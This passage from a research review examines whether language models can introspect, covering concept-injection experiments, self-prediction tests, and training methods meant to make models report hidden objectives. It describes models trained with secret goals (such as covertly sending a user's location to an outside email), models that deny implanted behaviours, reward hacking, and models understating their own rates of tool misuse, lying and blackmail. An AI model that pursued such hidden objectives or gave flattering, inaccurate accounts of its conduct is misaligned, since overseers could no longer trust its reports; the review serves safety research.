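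A second language model grades the answers. An answer counts as a success only if it makes sense, claims to detect a thought, names the right concept, and makes the claim before mentioning the concept. Without the last rule, a model could pass by noticing that it had written an odd word and inferring the injection from that. In one trial, for example, Claude Opus 4.1 denied any injection until it wrote "my typical amphitheaters" and remarked that this was odd.

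At the best strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. None of the released Claude models claimed to detect a thought in 100 control trials. Weak injections usually went unnoticed, while strong ones took over the answer. For example, a model injected with "vegetables" might just say that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Sometimes an injection clearly affected the model even though it denied detecting anything. After an injection of "ocean", it reported no injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. This is a small, artificial example of a state that influences what a model says but that the model does not report.

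These models date from 2025, so the success rates may not hold for the models of late 2026. Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable models that Lindsey tested and did best, but among the others, more capable models did not reliably do better. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just two of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept, so a model that hasn't been told to look for a strange state will probably not mention one.

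### Four criteria for introspective awareness

Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness. The first is accuracy, meaning that the model's description of its state is true. The second is grounding, meaning that the description would change if the state did. The third is internality, meaning that the state influences the description inside the network and not through words the model has already written. The fourth is metacognitive representation, meaning that the model represents the fact that it is in the state and is not just pushed towards saying a word.

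Concept injection tests the first three criteria fairly directly, since the researchers choose the state, can change it, and require the model to say it detects the state before naming it. It tests the fourth only indirectly, through the yes-or-no question, and Lindsey calls this an important limitation. A push towards the word "bread" does not by itself produce the answer "yes, I detect an injected thought", so some further step must connect the two. For the same reason, Morris and Plunkett, who raised the problem of causal bypassing, think the detection half of the task is the best existing test against it.

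Correctly naming the concept is weaker evidence of detection, because injecting the concept "bread" makes a model more likely to write "bread" whether or not it detected the injection. Models also add details that nobody can check, such as a claim that the thought seemed to stand out unnaturally. Lindsey suspects that models confabulate many of these details.

### Words put into the model's mouth

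Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to what models face in real use, where users can write part of a model's answer for it, often to trick it into dropping its usual behaviour. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and filled in an unrelated answer such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that, and it usually said it was an accident.

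Lindsey then repeated the test but injected "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, before the planted answer. Opus 4.1 accepted the word as its own more often and sometimes made up a reason why bread had come to mind, much as people in choice blindness experiments explain choices they never made. Injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" after the answer, did not have the same effect. The model therefore seems to have checked the word against its own earlier activations, which the injection had falsified.

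This check was most sensitive to injections just over halfway through the network, rather than two-thirds of the way. Lindsey takes the difference as a sign that models have several narrow mechanisms rather than one general ability to inspect themselves. If so, a model could be good at noticing injected concepts but have no way to notice a hidden goal.

### A bias towards answering yes

A model might seem to detect an injection only because the injection makes it say yes to any question. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. At first the model seemed to detect injections well, with 97.3% accuracy for the strongest injections at the first layer, after adjustment for its usual preference for "no". The researchers then made the same injections while asking factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater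 without equipment. They measured the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". The injection raised this difference by 3.19 for the question about injected thoughts and by 3.22 for the factual questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999.

The model's apparent success therefore came entirely from a general shift towards answering "yes". Lindsey had run a similar control on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in affirmative answers, so the same explanation does not fit Claude. But a high detection rate in any other model is hard to interpret without this control.

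Hahami and colleagues then ran tests in which a bias towards answering "yes" could not help the model. When they injected a concept into one of ten numbered sentences, Llama identified the right sentence up to 88% of the time, against 10% for guessing. When they made injections of different strengths into two sentences, it picked the stronger one up to 83% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Both abilities disappeared when the injections were made in later layers. Llama does seem to use information about its own activations in these tests, but the task may be easy, since Rubin and colleagues could locate such disturbances with a probe even in an untrained network.

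### Noticing a disturbance without knowing what it is

Lindsey's measure combines noticing an injection with naming the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured the two separately, injecting 821 concepts into the large open models Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the layer where each model did best, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent answers and Llama in 31.7%. Neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer.

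The wrong guesses suggest that the models detected little about the concepts the researchers had injected. If they had detected part of a concept, they might have guessed "toast" when the concept was "bread". Instead, 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". That was also Llama's most common wrong guess, and nobody knows why. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's guesses tended to be more concrete and pleasant than the injected concepts.

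Correct guesses also came later in Qwen's answers. Wrong guesses typically appeared about 12 words in, while correct ones appeared about 43 words in for one injection layer. When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began to answer, the model still reported injections about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less if the injection had been in the later half of the network. This fits an account in which the model first detects that something is wrong, and the continuing injection then pushes the right word into its answer.

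Lederman and Mahowald also found some of the bias that Hahami and colleagues described. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that a researcher had injected a thought into another model as into itself. Even in one of the better settings, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported thoughts injected into itself more often than either of these, so the bias doesn't explain the whole effect, but the raw detection rates are probably too high.

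Lederman and Mahowald compare their results to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which a real signal comes with a made-up explanation. They still call the detection introspection. They studied only injections, and they note that models may know their own preferences through some other mechanism.

### Whether detecting an anomaly counts as introspection

Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in the strong sense requires more than an accurate report of a change. The model must have privileged access, which means using information that is not available from the input alone. It must also perform second-order computation, which means representing something about its other representations. Singh and colleagues illustrate the second condition with a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be very accurate, but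 like a thermostat, it would not need to represent anything as a fact about itself.

Some earlier evidence failed even the first condition. Ji-An and colleagues had shown models example sentences labelled according to the models' own activations, and the models learned to label new sentences correctly. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could match or beat the models using only the initial representations of the input, before any layer had processed them. When Singh's team based the labels on an arbitrary pattern of activations unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy fell to about the level achieved by always giving the most common label.

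Concept injection meets the first condition, because the text stays the same. But in Lindsey's trials, the model's activations were unusual exactly when someone had altered them, so a model could succeed by detecting anything unusual. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial to test whether models were detecting the alteration itself or just something unusual. They left the activations alone and put a misleading instruction before the question, telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and had to bring it up constantly.

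The table shows how often three of the models claimed an injection when their only options were "injection" and "no injection".

| Model | Nothing done | Concept injected | Misleading instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma never raised a false alarm in ordinary trials, so it would have looked trustworthy in the original design. But it claimed an injection far more often after the misleading instruction than after a real injection. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which reproduced Lindsey's pattern more clearly, also mistook the instruction for an injection. When the researchers added "prompt manipulation" as a third option, the models still could not reliably distinguish the instruction from a real injection. In one version of this test, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 40.2% of real injections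 correctly and 37.6% as prompt manipulation.

This is good evidence that these models detect something more general than tampering with their activations, but it does not show that they fail to monitor themselves. Singh and colleagues accept that a model could represent its own state accurately without knowing where the state came from, and that a model could pass their test without second-order computation. They also could not run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

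### What happens inside the network

Researchers can make some progress on this dispute by finding which parts of a network produce the report. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, mainly with Gemma 3 27B. When they injected at layer 37 of 62, the model detected about 39% of injections with no false alarms. The same model did much worse in Singh and colleagues' study, which shows how much the results depend on the set-up.

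The researchers found two kinds of features involved in detection. "Gate" features, in the later layers, push the model towards its default answer of "no". Hundreds of thousands of "evidence carriers", in earlier layers, respond to disturbances in particular directions. When enough evidence carriers become active, they suppress the gates, and the model can then say yes. Resetting the most important gates to their undisturbed values reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from a run with an injection into a run without one made the model claim an injection up to 25.1% of the time. The model's answer evidently depends on the gates, even when there is nothing to detect.

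This mechanism is more complicated than a general push towards "yes". If one direction in the activations meant "yes", injecting it should make the model report a thought, and injecting its opposite should not. But for 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model reported a thought both when the difference between the two vectors was injected and when the opposite of that difference was. Macar and colleagues also found that detecting an injection and naming it rely on largely separate mechanisms, which supports Lederman and Mahowald.

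*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division between detecting a change and locating it in three smaller models. The researchers injected a concept at one of ten places in a text and asked the model to name the place or answer "none". The models' average accuracy ranged from 44% to 66%, counting only the concepts that each model located best. One set of attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text, influenced whether the model reported a change. One or two heads in a later layer helped select the place. When the researchers made these later heads attend to a different place, the models usually named that place.

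Macar and colleagues had found that no single attention head mattered much in Gemma 3 27B. That may be compatible with the result from Zou and colleagues, who altered 32 heads at a time, because losing one head would have little effect if many others did the same job. Zou and colleagues also injected random vectors as large as the concept vectors, and the models located these less accurately than chance. The models were therefore doing more than measuring the size of a disturbance, which is all that the rule imagined by Singh and colleagues would do. Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspection, as long as the report depends on the internal change and is not just a direct translation of it into words.

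Training can also make a model worse at reporting what it has detected. Many models learn to refuse certain requests and to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusal from Gemma's activations, detection of weaker injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. So in many trials, the original model didn't report an injection that it could have reported.

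Training can also create the ability to detect injections. The Gemma base model reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. The open model OLMo 3.1 32B could not detect injections reliably after supervised fine-tuning on good answers, but it could after further training on pairs of better and worse answers. None of this training was aimed at detecting injections, and the researchers do not know why it had this effect.

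### How much to ask of introspection

Comșa and Shanahan define introspection more broadly, without most of the conditions these researchers are arguing about. They count Gemini's estimate of its own sampling temperature as introspection. Their definition fits theories like Carruthers', in which people also know themselves by interpretation.

Even this modest ability was unreliable. When Comșa and Shanahan raised the temperature, Gemini denied having a temperature setting. It usually denied having one at the default temperature too, when nobody had told it that language models have one.

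Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply that this definition leaves out what makes introspection useful. They propose that a process is introspection only if it gives information about a system's internal states more reliably than an outsider could get it with the same amount of computation or less. The model's estimate of its temperature would not qualify if anyone could infer the temperature as reliably from the same transcript with no more computation. Lindsey finds their definition more convincing than Comșa and Shanahan's.

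A model would need this stricter kind of introspection to warn developers about a value that has not yet shown in its behaviour.

### A disturbance and a lasting value

In all these experiments, the model had to notice a state that was out of place. Lindsey suggests that a model might detect an injection by comparing its activations with those it would expect in that context. A value acquired in training would not stand out in this way, because the same training also shaped what is normal for the model, and the model has no earlier version of itself to compare with.

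The experiment with planted words raises a similar problem. The model disowned a word that did not match its earlier activations. But if training has given a model a tendency to skip the hard part of a task, the decision to skip it will match the activations that led up to it. The model could correctly accept the decision as its own and have no sign that anything was wrong.

To help Gemma report injections, Macar and colleagues trained a single vector that was added to its activations on every input, which made it something like a permanent disturbance. Detection rose by about 75 percentage points on concepts not used in the training. In control trials, Gemma never reported an injection, although the vector was still altering its activations. This shows that a model can treat a permanent change as normal while getting better at detecting injections. It doesn't show that models are unable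 to notice permanent changes, because the training had rewarded "no" in control trials.

A model might still be able to describe a lasting tendency without noticing that it is unusual. Lindsey cites an experiment in which researchers made a model prefer risky choices using only a constant vector, and the model could still describe itself as risk-seeking. Whatever produced that description had to carry information about the tendency. The detection mechanism that Lederman and Mahowald studied seems to carry very little such information, so a model's ability to notice injections is weak evidence that it could report what it values.

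A harmful character that appears only after a trigger is closer to an injection, because the model's activations could change abruptly. But the trigger is part of the text, so the new activations might fit the context. The new character might also be worse at noticing the change. Macar and colleagues found that Gemma detected injections most reliably as the Assistant and confabulated when they recast the conversation as a story or a dialogue between characters called Alice and Bob.

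## Whether models can describe and predict their own behaviour

A model could be poor at detecting changes to its activations and still describe its own tendencies accurately. The best evidence for this comes from models that researchers have trained to have a habit without describing it to them. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing gambles over guaranteed rewards, and then asked the models about themselves. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* quotes one result, in which a model that had learned to write insecure code could state, "The code I write is insecure". Researchers call this ability behavioural self-awareness.

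### Habits that models can name

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen et al., 2025) repeated three of these experiments on open models. The habits were taking risks, writing insecure code, and playing a game in which the model steers a conversation until the other person says a secret word, such as "ring", that the model must not say. The researchers then asked the models questions like "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" or asked for a film title containing the secret word.

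Training a very small adapter on a single layer was enough for the models to describe their trained habits. Their answers matched the habit 100% of the time for risk, 85% for insecure code, and 66% and 56% for two secret words. The figures were about the same when the researchers replaced the adapter with one constant vector, trained only to make the model produce the habit. But with the vector for risk, only about 20% of answers to questions about code matched, and the vector for code had even less effect on questions about risk. So the models had not gained a general ability to describe themselves. Learning each habit seems to have also taught them to describe that habit.

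A simple explanation may be that the vector represents something like "risk", and so makes the model more likely both to take the gamble and to use the word "risk" when it describes itself. The description would then be true and have the same cause as the behaviour, but we couldn't expect the same of a habit that doesn't come from such a vector.

Models can also report a much broader change. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) made three sizes of GPT-4.1 broadly misaligned by training them on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they asked the models whether they were, for example, aligned or misaligned, good or evil, honest or dishonest. They also asked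 indirectly, by having the model answer an unrelated question in one of two languages, depending on which trait applied to it.

| Stage | Self-rating (1 = misaligned) | Measured harmfulness (1 = harmful) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| After wrong trivia | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| After correct trivia | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| After insecure code | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| After secure code | 0.22 | 0.24 |

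The paper's text also gives the trivia models' self-rating as 0.90, but its tables show that 0.90 was their score on a separate test of stated intentions.

The self-ratings moved in the right direction each time, and across 15 models their rank correlation with harmfulness was 0.79. The third row is more worrying. Nearly all the remaining harmfulness was in the two smaller models, whose average harmfulness had fallen only from about 0.67 to about 0.55, while their average self-rating had fallen from 0.66 to 0.20. The two scales are not directly comparable, but a developer who relied on the self-ratings would have thought the realignment had worked much better than it had.

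The trivia models might also call themselves misaligned because they have learned to give wrong answers. People expect an AI assistant to say that it is aligned, so "misaligned" is the obvious wrong answer. This explanation fits less well for the models trained on code, and their self-ratings changed less. Vaugrante and colleagues accept that their models may simply have learned to describe themselves as misaligned.

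### Predicting one's own answers

Self-ratings are hard to check because no one knows exactly what a rating of 0.67 should correspond to. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, devised a test with definite answers. They asked a model what the second character of its output would be if it had to continue the text "Early in 1931, the". If it would write "Kingdom of Nejd", the correct answer is "i". For other prompts, they asked whether its answer would be an even number, or whether it would favour making money.

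Without special training, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B on facts about its own behaviour and trained GPT-4o, a more capable model, on the same facts about Llama. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, by 17 percentage points. This suggests that Llama has privileged access to information about itself, since both models had learned from the same examples. The method failed when the model had to predict something about a long answer, such as a story.

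Llama may have succeeded by starting to work out its answer internally and reading off the second character. Singh and colleagues point out that this would be privileged access without any representation of the model's own states. Lindsey discusses a further objection, that models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and a model resembles itself most. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) makes the related point that two models with different training data may differ in how well they predict one of the two, even if neither can introspect.

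Later tests have produced conflicting results, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on privileged access mixed. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Neither model predicted the effects on its own answers better than the other model did after training on the same data. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, models could not judge the temperature setting used to generate their own text any better than other models could.

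*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports the most positive recent result. It introduces Introspect-Bench, a set of four tasks for which the models get no special training. A model must predict a particular word of its answer, predict the choice it would make after reasoning through an ethical dilemma, identify which of five versions of a question led to an answer it gave, and write clues from which a fresh copy of itself can guess a secret word. On average, models did better on themselves than other models did on them, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.021). Naphade and colleagues conclude that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning the way they turn inputs into outputs.

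The task with clues doesn't need self-knowledge, though, because a copy may understand the clues just by associating words in the same way. In the dilemmas, when GPT-5.2 predicted its considered choice without reasoning, the prediction was closer to that choice than its immediate answer was. The prediction may reflect self-knowledge or general knowledge of what careful reasoners tend to choose.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations instead of predictions. A model judged a case, for instance whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its judgement. A second model then predicted the first model's judgement of a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

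gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation that raised accuracy from 70% to 79% would achieve 9 of the 30 percentage points of possible improvement, a gain of 30%. Across 18 models, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations by other models that had reached the same judgement helped less, even when those models were stronger. This is fairly good evidence that a model's account of a particular decision contains information an outsider would miss.

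But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The explanation was plausible but didn't mention gender, which had apparently decided the case.

### Asking about AI agents in general

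Developers mostly want to know how often a model will misbehave and in which situations. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested this with nine evaluations, covering demographic bias, factual accuracy, sycophancy, reward hacking, misuse of forbidden tools, lying under pressure, two kinds of behaviour by an airline's customer service agent, and extreme acts such as blackmail. It ran them on six small and medium-sized models, and on Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both with and without reasoning, which made twelve entries in total.

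In the sycophancy test, for example, a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly, and the user insists that another option is right. The researchers measured how often the model gave up its correct answer in each academic subject. They also asked the model how many times out of 100 it would do this, then calculated the correlation between its predictions and the measured rates across subjects.

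Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would give in 0% of the time on every subject, so its predictions did not distinguish the subjects where it is more likely to give in. When the researchers showed it the exact questions, its predictions had a correlation of 0.20 with its behaviour. The average rate at which other models gave in correlated more strongly with Llama's rate, at 0.37. AI models evidently tend to give in on the same subjects, so a model could reach a correlation of 0.20 by knowing how AI assistants behave, without knowing anything about itself in particular.

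Blandfort and Pawar therefore asked every model the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". If a model knows about itself, it should predict its own behaviour better when the question is about itself than when it is about AI agents in general. For each method, the table gives the average correlation with the model's behaviour across all the evaluations where that method applied.

| What the predictor sees | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI agents in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
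|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking about the model itself did not. The gap between 0.24 and 0.28 could be due to chance. Models also had no particular advantage when using their own records. A model's predictions reached 0.19 when it was given a record of its measured behaviour in other situations, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 from the same record.

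The last column makes the other models look somewhat better than they are, because averaging several forecasts removes some of their errors. A fairer comparison takes each model's answers separately and checks how well they fit its own behaviour and that of the other models. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and at 0.25 with the behaviour of the others. If models were describing themselves, the first correlation should be clearly higher.

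A result like this means little if all models behave alike, since there would then be nothing specific to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much there was to know with

share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average behaviour of other models, and c is the highest correlation possible given the measurement noise. The share was about 0.04 for factual accuracy, where models mostly find the same subjects hard, so we learn almost nothing from failure there. It was as high as 0.97 for following the airline's policy, but that test had only seven situations to predict, and the models saw only the beginning of each conversation.

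The models could describe themselves with some accuracy. After the researchers accounted for the average behaviour of other models, answers based on the exact items still correlated with behaviour at 0.12, mainly because of the tests of bias and sycophancy. Some of that correlation could come from reading the items well rather than from self-knowledge. The three frontier models did not describe themselves detectably better than the smaller ones, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement.

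In these tests, overseers who had never spoken to a model would often have predicted its behaviour better than the model did, by using the average behaviour of other models. That average had a correlation of 0.53 with the model's own behaviour. The comparison is uneven, because the overseers would have measurements that the model lacks. But the definition of unknowing misalignment doesn't require the overseers and the model to be equally informed, and developers usually have measurements of other models.

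### Why the results conflict

The studies conflict partly because they asked different questions. Bozoukov and colleagues asked whether a model takes risks at all, while Blandfort and Pawar mainly asked whether it knows in which situations it misbehaves more. A person can know that they are impatient without knowing which situations make them most impatient. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models were also wrong about how often they misbehaved overall. In the test with forbidden tools, every model predicted that it would use them practically never, including models that used them often.

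Researchers implanted the habits that models described well, which may also have made them easier to describe. An implanted habit is usually uniform, has an obvious name, and may depend on one direction in the activations that is present whenever the model runs. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that an ordinary tendency is different. A model computes its answer to a prompt as it processes that prompt, so the information is there to report. But how often it gives in to users across thousands of conversations is a fact about its weights that may not be represented in any single run. They propose training a probe to look for such rates in a model's activations.

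They also report a result that fits this. They trained four models much as Binder and colleagues did, and Llama 3.3 70B became much better at predicting single answers, rising from 45.8% to 73.6%. Its predictions of its general tendencies hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.18 before training and 0.19 after. Binder and colleagues may well be right that models can learn to predict single answers, but this ability seems separate from knowing how they tend to behave.

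However, models cannot always describe a trait that has been implanted in them. The smaller Qwen3 models learned the preferences of invented shoppers but could not describe them, and Llama 3.1 8B learned to avoid butter and garlic but rarely said so. Nobody seems to have taken a tendency that one model has naturally, implanted it at the same strength in a similar model, and asked both about it, which would be the most direct comparison of natural and implanted traits.

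The strength of a trait also explains some of the difference. The trivia models were more harmful than the code models and rated themselves as worse. But models can fail to report even strong tendencies. In the tests of extreme acts, models read the complete scenario and still predicted that they would choose the harmful act almost 0% of the time, although some chose it in up to 85% of runs of a scenario.

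Some of the earlier results also lack controls. Vaugrante and colleagues' misaligned models should also be asked to rate other AI systems. If they call every assistant evil, their training has changed what they say about AI in general, and their self-ratings are not self-knowledge. The experiments on risk and insecure code need the same check, since the example questions Bozoukov and colleagues list are all about the model itself. The dilemmas in Introspect-Bench would be more informative if models also predicted what a capable AI agent would choose after careful thought.

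Other results need this control less, including those of Plunkett and colleagues, who gave their invented shoppers random preferences. Mayne and colleagues already compared self-explanations with explanations from other models. They could make the comparison stricter by telling a model that one of its own judgements came from another AI, then asking it to explain that judgement.

### Self-deception or trained manners

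Models in Blandfort and Pawar's tests consistently made more flattering predictions about themselves than about AI agents in general. In the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, models given only a description predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves, and models shown the exact items predicted rates 9 points lower. For factual accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it needs confirming.

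The next table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the rates predicted from a description and the measured rates. A negative number means the model's prediction was too low.

| Evaluation | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | −8 | +5 |
| Reward hacking | −2 | +31 |
| Breaking the airline's policy | −12 | −5 |
| Misuse of forbidden tools | −42 | −35 |
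| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 |
| Blackmail and other extreme acts | −33 | −17 |
| Factual accuracy | −8 | −15 |

A more flattering answer can be at least as accurate as a less flattering one. For reward hacking, the models estimated their own average rate almost correctly but greatly overestimated the rate for AI agents in general. In the other tests of misbehaviour, they underestimated their own rates, in three cases by at least a third of all runs.

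One explanation is that a well-trained assistant may treat "Would you do this?" as a request for a commitment rather than a forecast. In some cases the model replied "I would not" and gave a rate of exactly zero. When the same question was about AI agents in general, it reasoned that a typical assistant would "heavily weight the user's confidence" and predicted 100%. The denials were also stronger when the question sounded more incriminating. A Gemini model predicted an average reward hacking rate of 75%, but this fell to 0% when the description stated that reward hacking meant picking a wrong answer for points.

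Blandfort and Pawar tested whether the six smaller models knew how they behaved but gave socially acceptable answers instead. They used a method from survey research that lets a model answer without admitting to any particular behaviour. They gave a model a list of behaviours, asked only how many it would engage in, and compared the totals for lists with and without the behaviour they were studying. The resulting estimates had no correlation with the models' actual behaviour. Asking in slang, with the reassurance that models do this all the time, produced useful answers from only one model. These results make it less likely that the models generally knew their own rates and were concealing them, though Blandfort and Pawar say they can't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

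The case for self-deception is that the models seem to apply a theory to others that they don't apply to themselves. The same model often gives a less biased answer when asked about someone else, whereas in the bystander experiments outsiders made the same mistake as the participants. Training could also have given the models something like a motive by rewarding modest promises and penalising admissions.

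But self-deception requires a false belief, and these results don't show that the models had any belief about their own rates. The answers could be explained just as well, with fewer assumptions, if the models didn't know their rates and had been trained to answer politely. Researchers could test this by making a model act on its prediction, for example by deciding how much of its own work to send for a costly check. A model that is only being polite should order enough checks, while one that believes its own denials should order too few. An ignorant model should also order too few, so to tell the last two apart, researchers would need to see how many checks the model orders for the same work by another AI.

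## Training models to report hidden objectives

Training can improve a model's self-reports by making the model more likely to say what it was already able to report, or by enabling it to report something in its network that it previously could not. A method can score well on a test of self-reports by doing either, so interpreting the score requires knowing what the tested models were able to report before training.

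### What happens when nobody rewards honest reports

A model trained to admit its failures may not keep admitting them after further training. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, tested this on a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. They first taught the model to say when its attempt had failed, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions. Across 20 runs of the same procedure, the resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but they admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. In another test, tiny differences in how the computer rounded its arithmetic alone made that share vary from 19% to 85%.

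The same instability appeared in a behavior unrelated to honesty. The researchers trained the model to say "Thanks for the question." without any rule about when to say it, and after reinforcement learning the phrase appeared in anywhere from 0% to 90% of answers. When they tied the phrase to a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. So if a model isn't rewarded or penalized for reporting its failures, whether it keeps reporting them can depend largely on chance.

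The models that stayed silent may still have recognised their errors. Inserting the blank line that normally came before an admission made admissions more frequent and more consistent, while adding a message that a checker had found the answer wrong did not make them more consistent. The models therefore seem more likely to have had trouble starting the report than recognising the error, but as Feng and colleagues point out, silence alone doesn't show which it was.

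### Learning to admit mistakes

Self-report fine-tuning trains a model to admit small errors in the hope that it will then admit more serious things. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, wrote 385 school-level questions and used each in two example conversations. In one the model answers correctly, and in the other it answers falsely. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these 770 examples, so it learned both to make the mistakes and to admit them.

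They tested the model on four long tasks in which its instructions gave it a second objective and told it to keep this secret. In one, it had to plan a day trip while also sharing the user's location indefinitely with an outside email address. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether it had a hidden objective and calculated

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of admissions that were true, and recall is the share of cases with a secret objective in which the model admitted it. The trained model scored 0.98, while the original GPT-4.1 scored 0 because it never admitted anything. The trained model also revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its objective, depending on the task, while the original revealed none. After the training, the model still carried out the secret objectives about as successfully as before.

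Other versions of the training help explain this result. When the model learned only to admit false answers already in the conversation, and not to produce them, it revealed no details on any task. Another version used very hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong. Training it to give correct admissions that contradicted its beliefs had little effect on the secret tasks, but training it to give admissions that matched its mistaken beliefs worked much better. The method therefore seems to strengthen the connection between what a model represents as true and what it says, which would not help a model that is sincerely wrong about its values.

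Li and colleagues accept that a model might learn an objective from examples of behaviour and be unable to put it into words. Their test couldn't have revealed that problem, because the secret objective was written in the model's instructions and the model only had to be willing to repeat it. Some of the confessions may have come from the model becoming less likely to obey its system prompt. After training, it followed the system prompt over a conflicting user request 61% of the time, down from 72% before training. The researchers think this contributed but was probably not the main cause.

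In OpenAI work by Joglekar and colleagues (2025), a model gives its main answer and then writes a separate confession. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method missed few cases of misbehaviour, and that the reward for an honest confession does not depend on how well the model did the task. Separate rewards let the model keep what it gained from a shortcut and gain more by admitting to it, whereas under a single reward the admission could lose it that gain. But something still has to judge whether a confession is honest, and a judge that can't detect a fault has no good way to reward the model for admitting it.

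### Introspection adapters

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, worked with behaviours that models had learned in training and could not read in their instructions. They made hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B and trained each to have a known behaviour. One copy mentioned tidal pools whatever the subject, another added mistakes when asked to fix spelling, and another played down fire risks. The researchers then trained a single adapter that should make any copy describe its own behaviour. The loss was

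L(A) = −E[log p(y | x, M + Δᵢ + A)]

Here M is the original model, Δᵢ is the change to its weights that gave copy i its behaviour, and A is the introspection adapter. The question x might ask whether the model has any unusual characteristics, and y is a correct description of copy i's behaviour. E is the average over copies and questions. Only A changes during this training. Different copies get similar questions but need different answers, so to do well the adapter has to produce descriptions that depend on Δᵢ.

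The adapter also reported behaviours that were not there, so the researchers added a second training stage using copies they had held back. Another language model scored the adapter's reports for accuracy from 1 to 10. Training then favoured reports that scored at least 7 over reports that scored at least two points lower.

The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and have learned to deny them. An AI investigator using the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% using the next-best tool. The investigator could make ten guesses about each model and needed only one to be right, so individual reports were less reliable than 59% might suggest.

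The adapter seems to draw mostly on information the models already have. On a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, the researchers replaced it with one constant vector at one layer, and the copies still reported correctly 2.4 times as often as they did without an adapter. The vector is the same for every copy, so the differences between their correct reports must come from the copies themselves. Single-layer adapters also worked less well when placed past the middle of the network, as we would expect if the computation that produces the reports happens in the middle layers.

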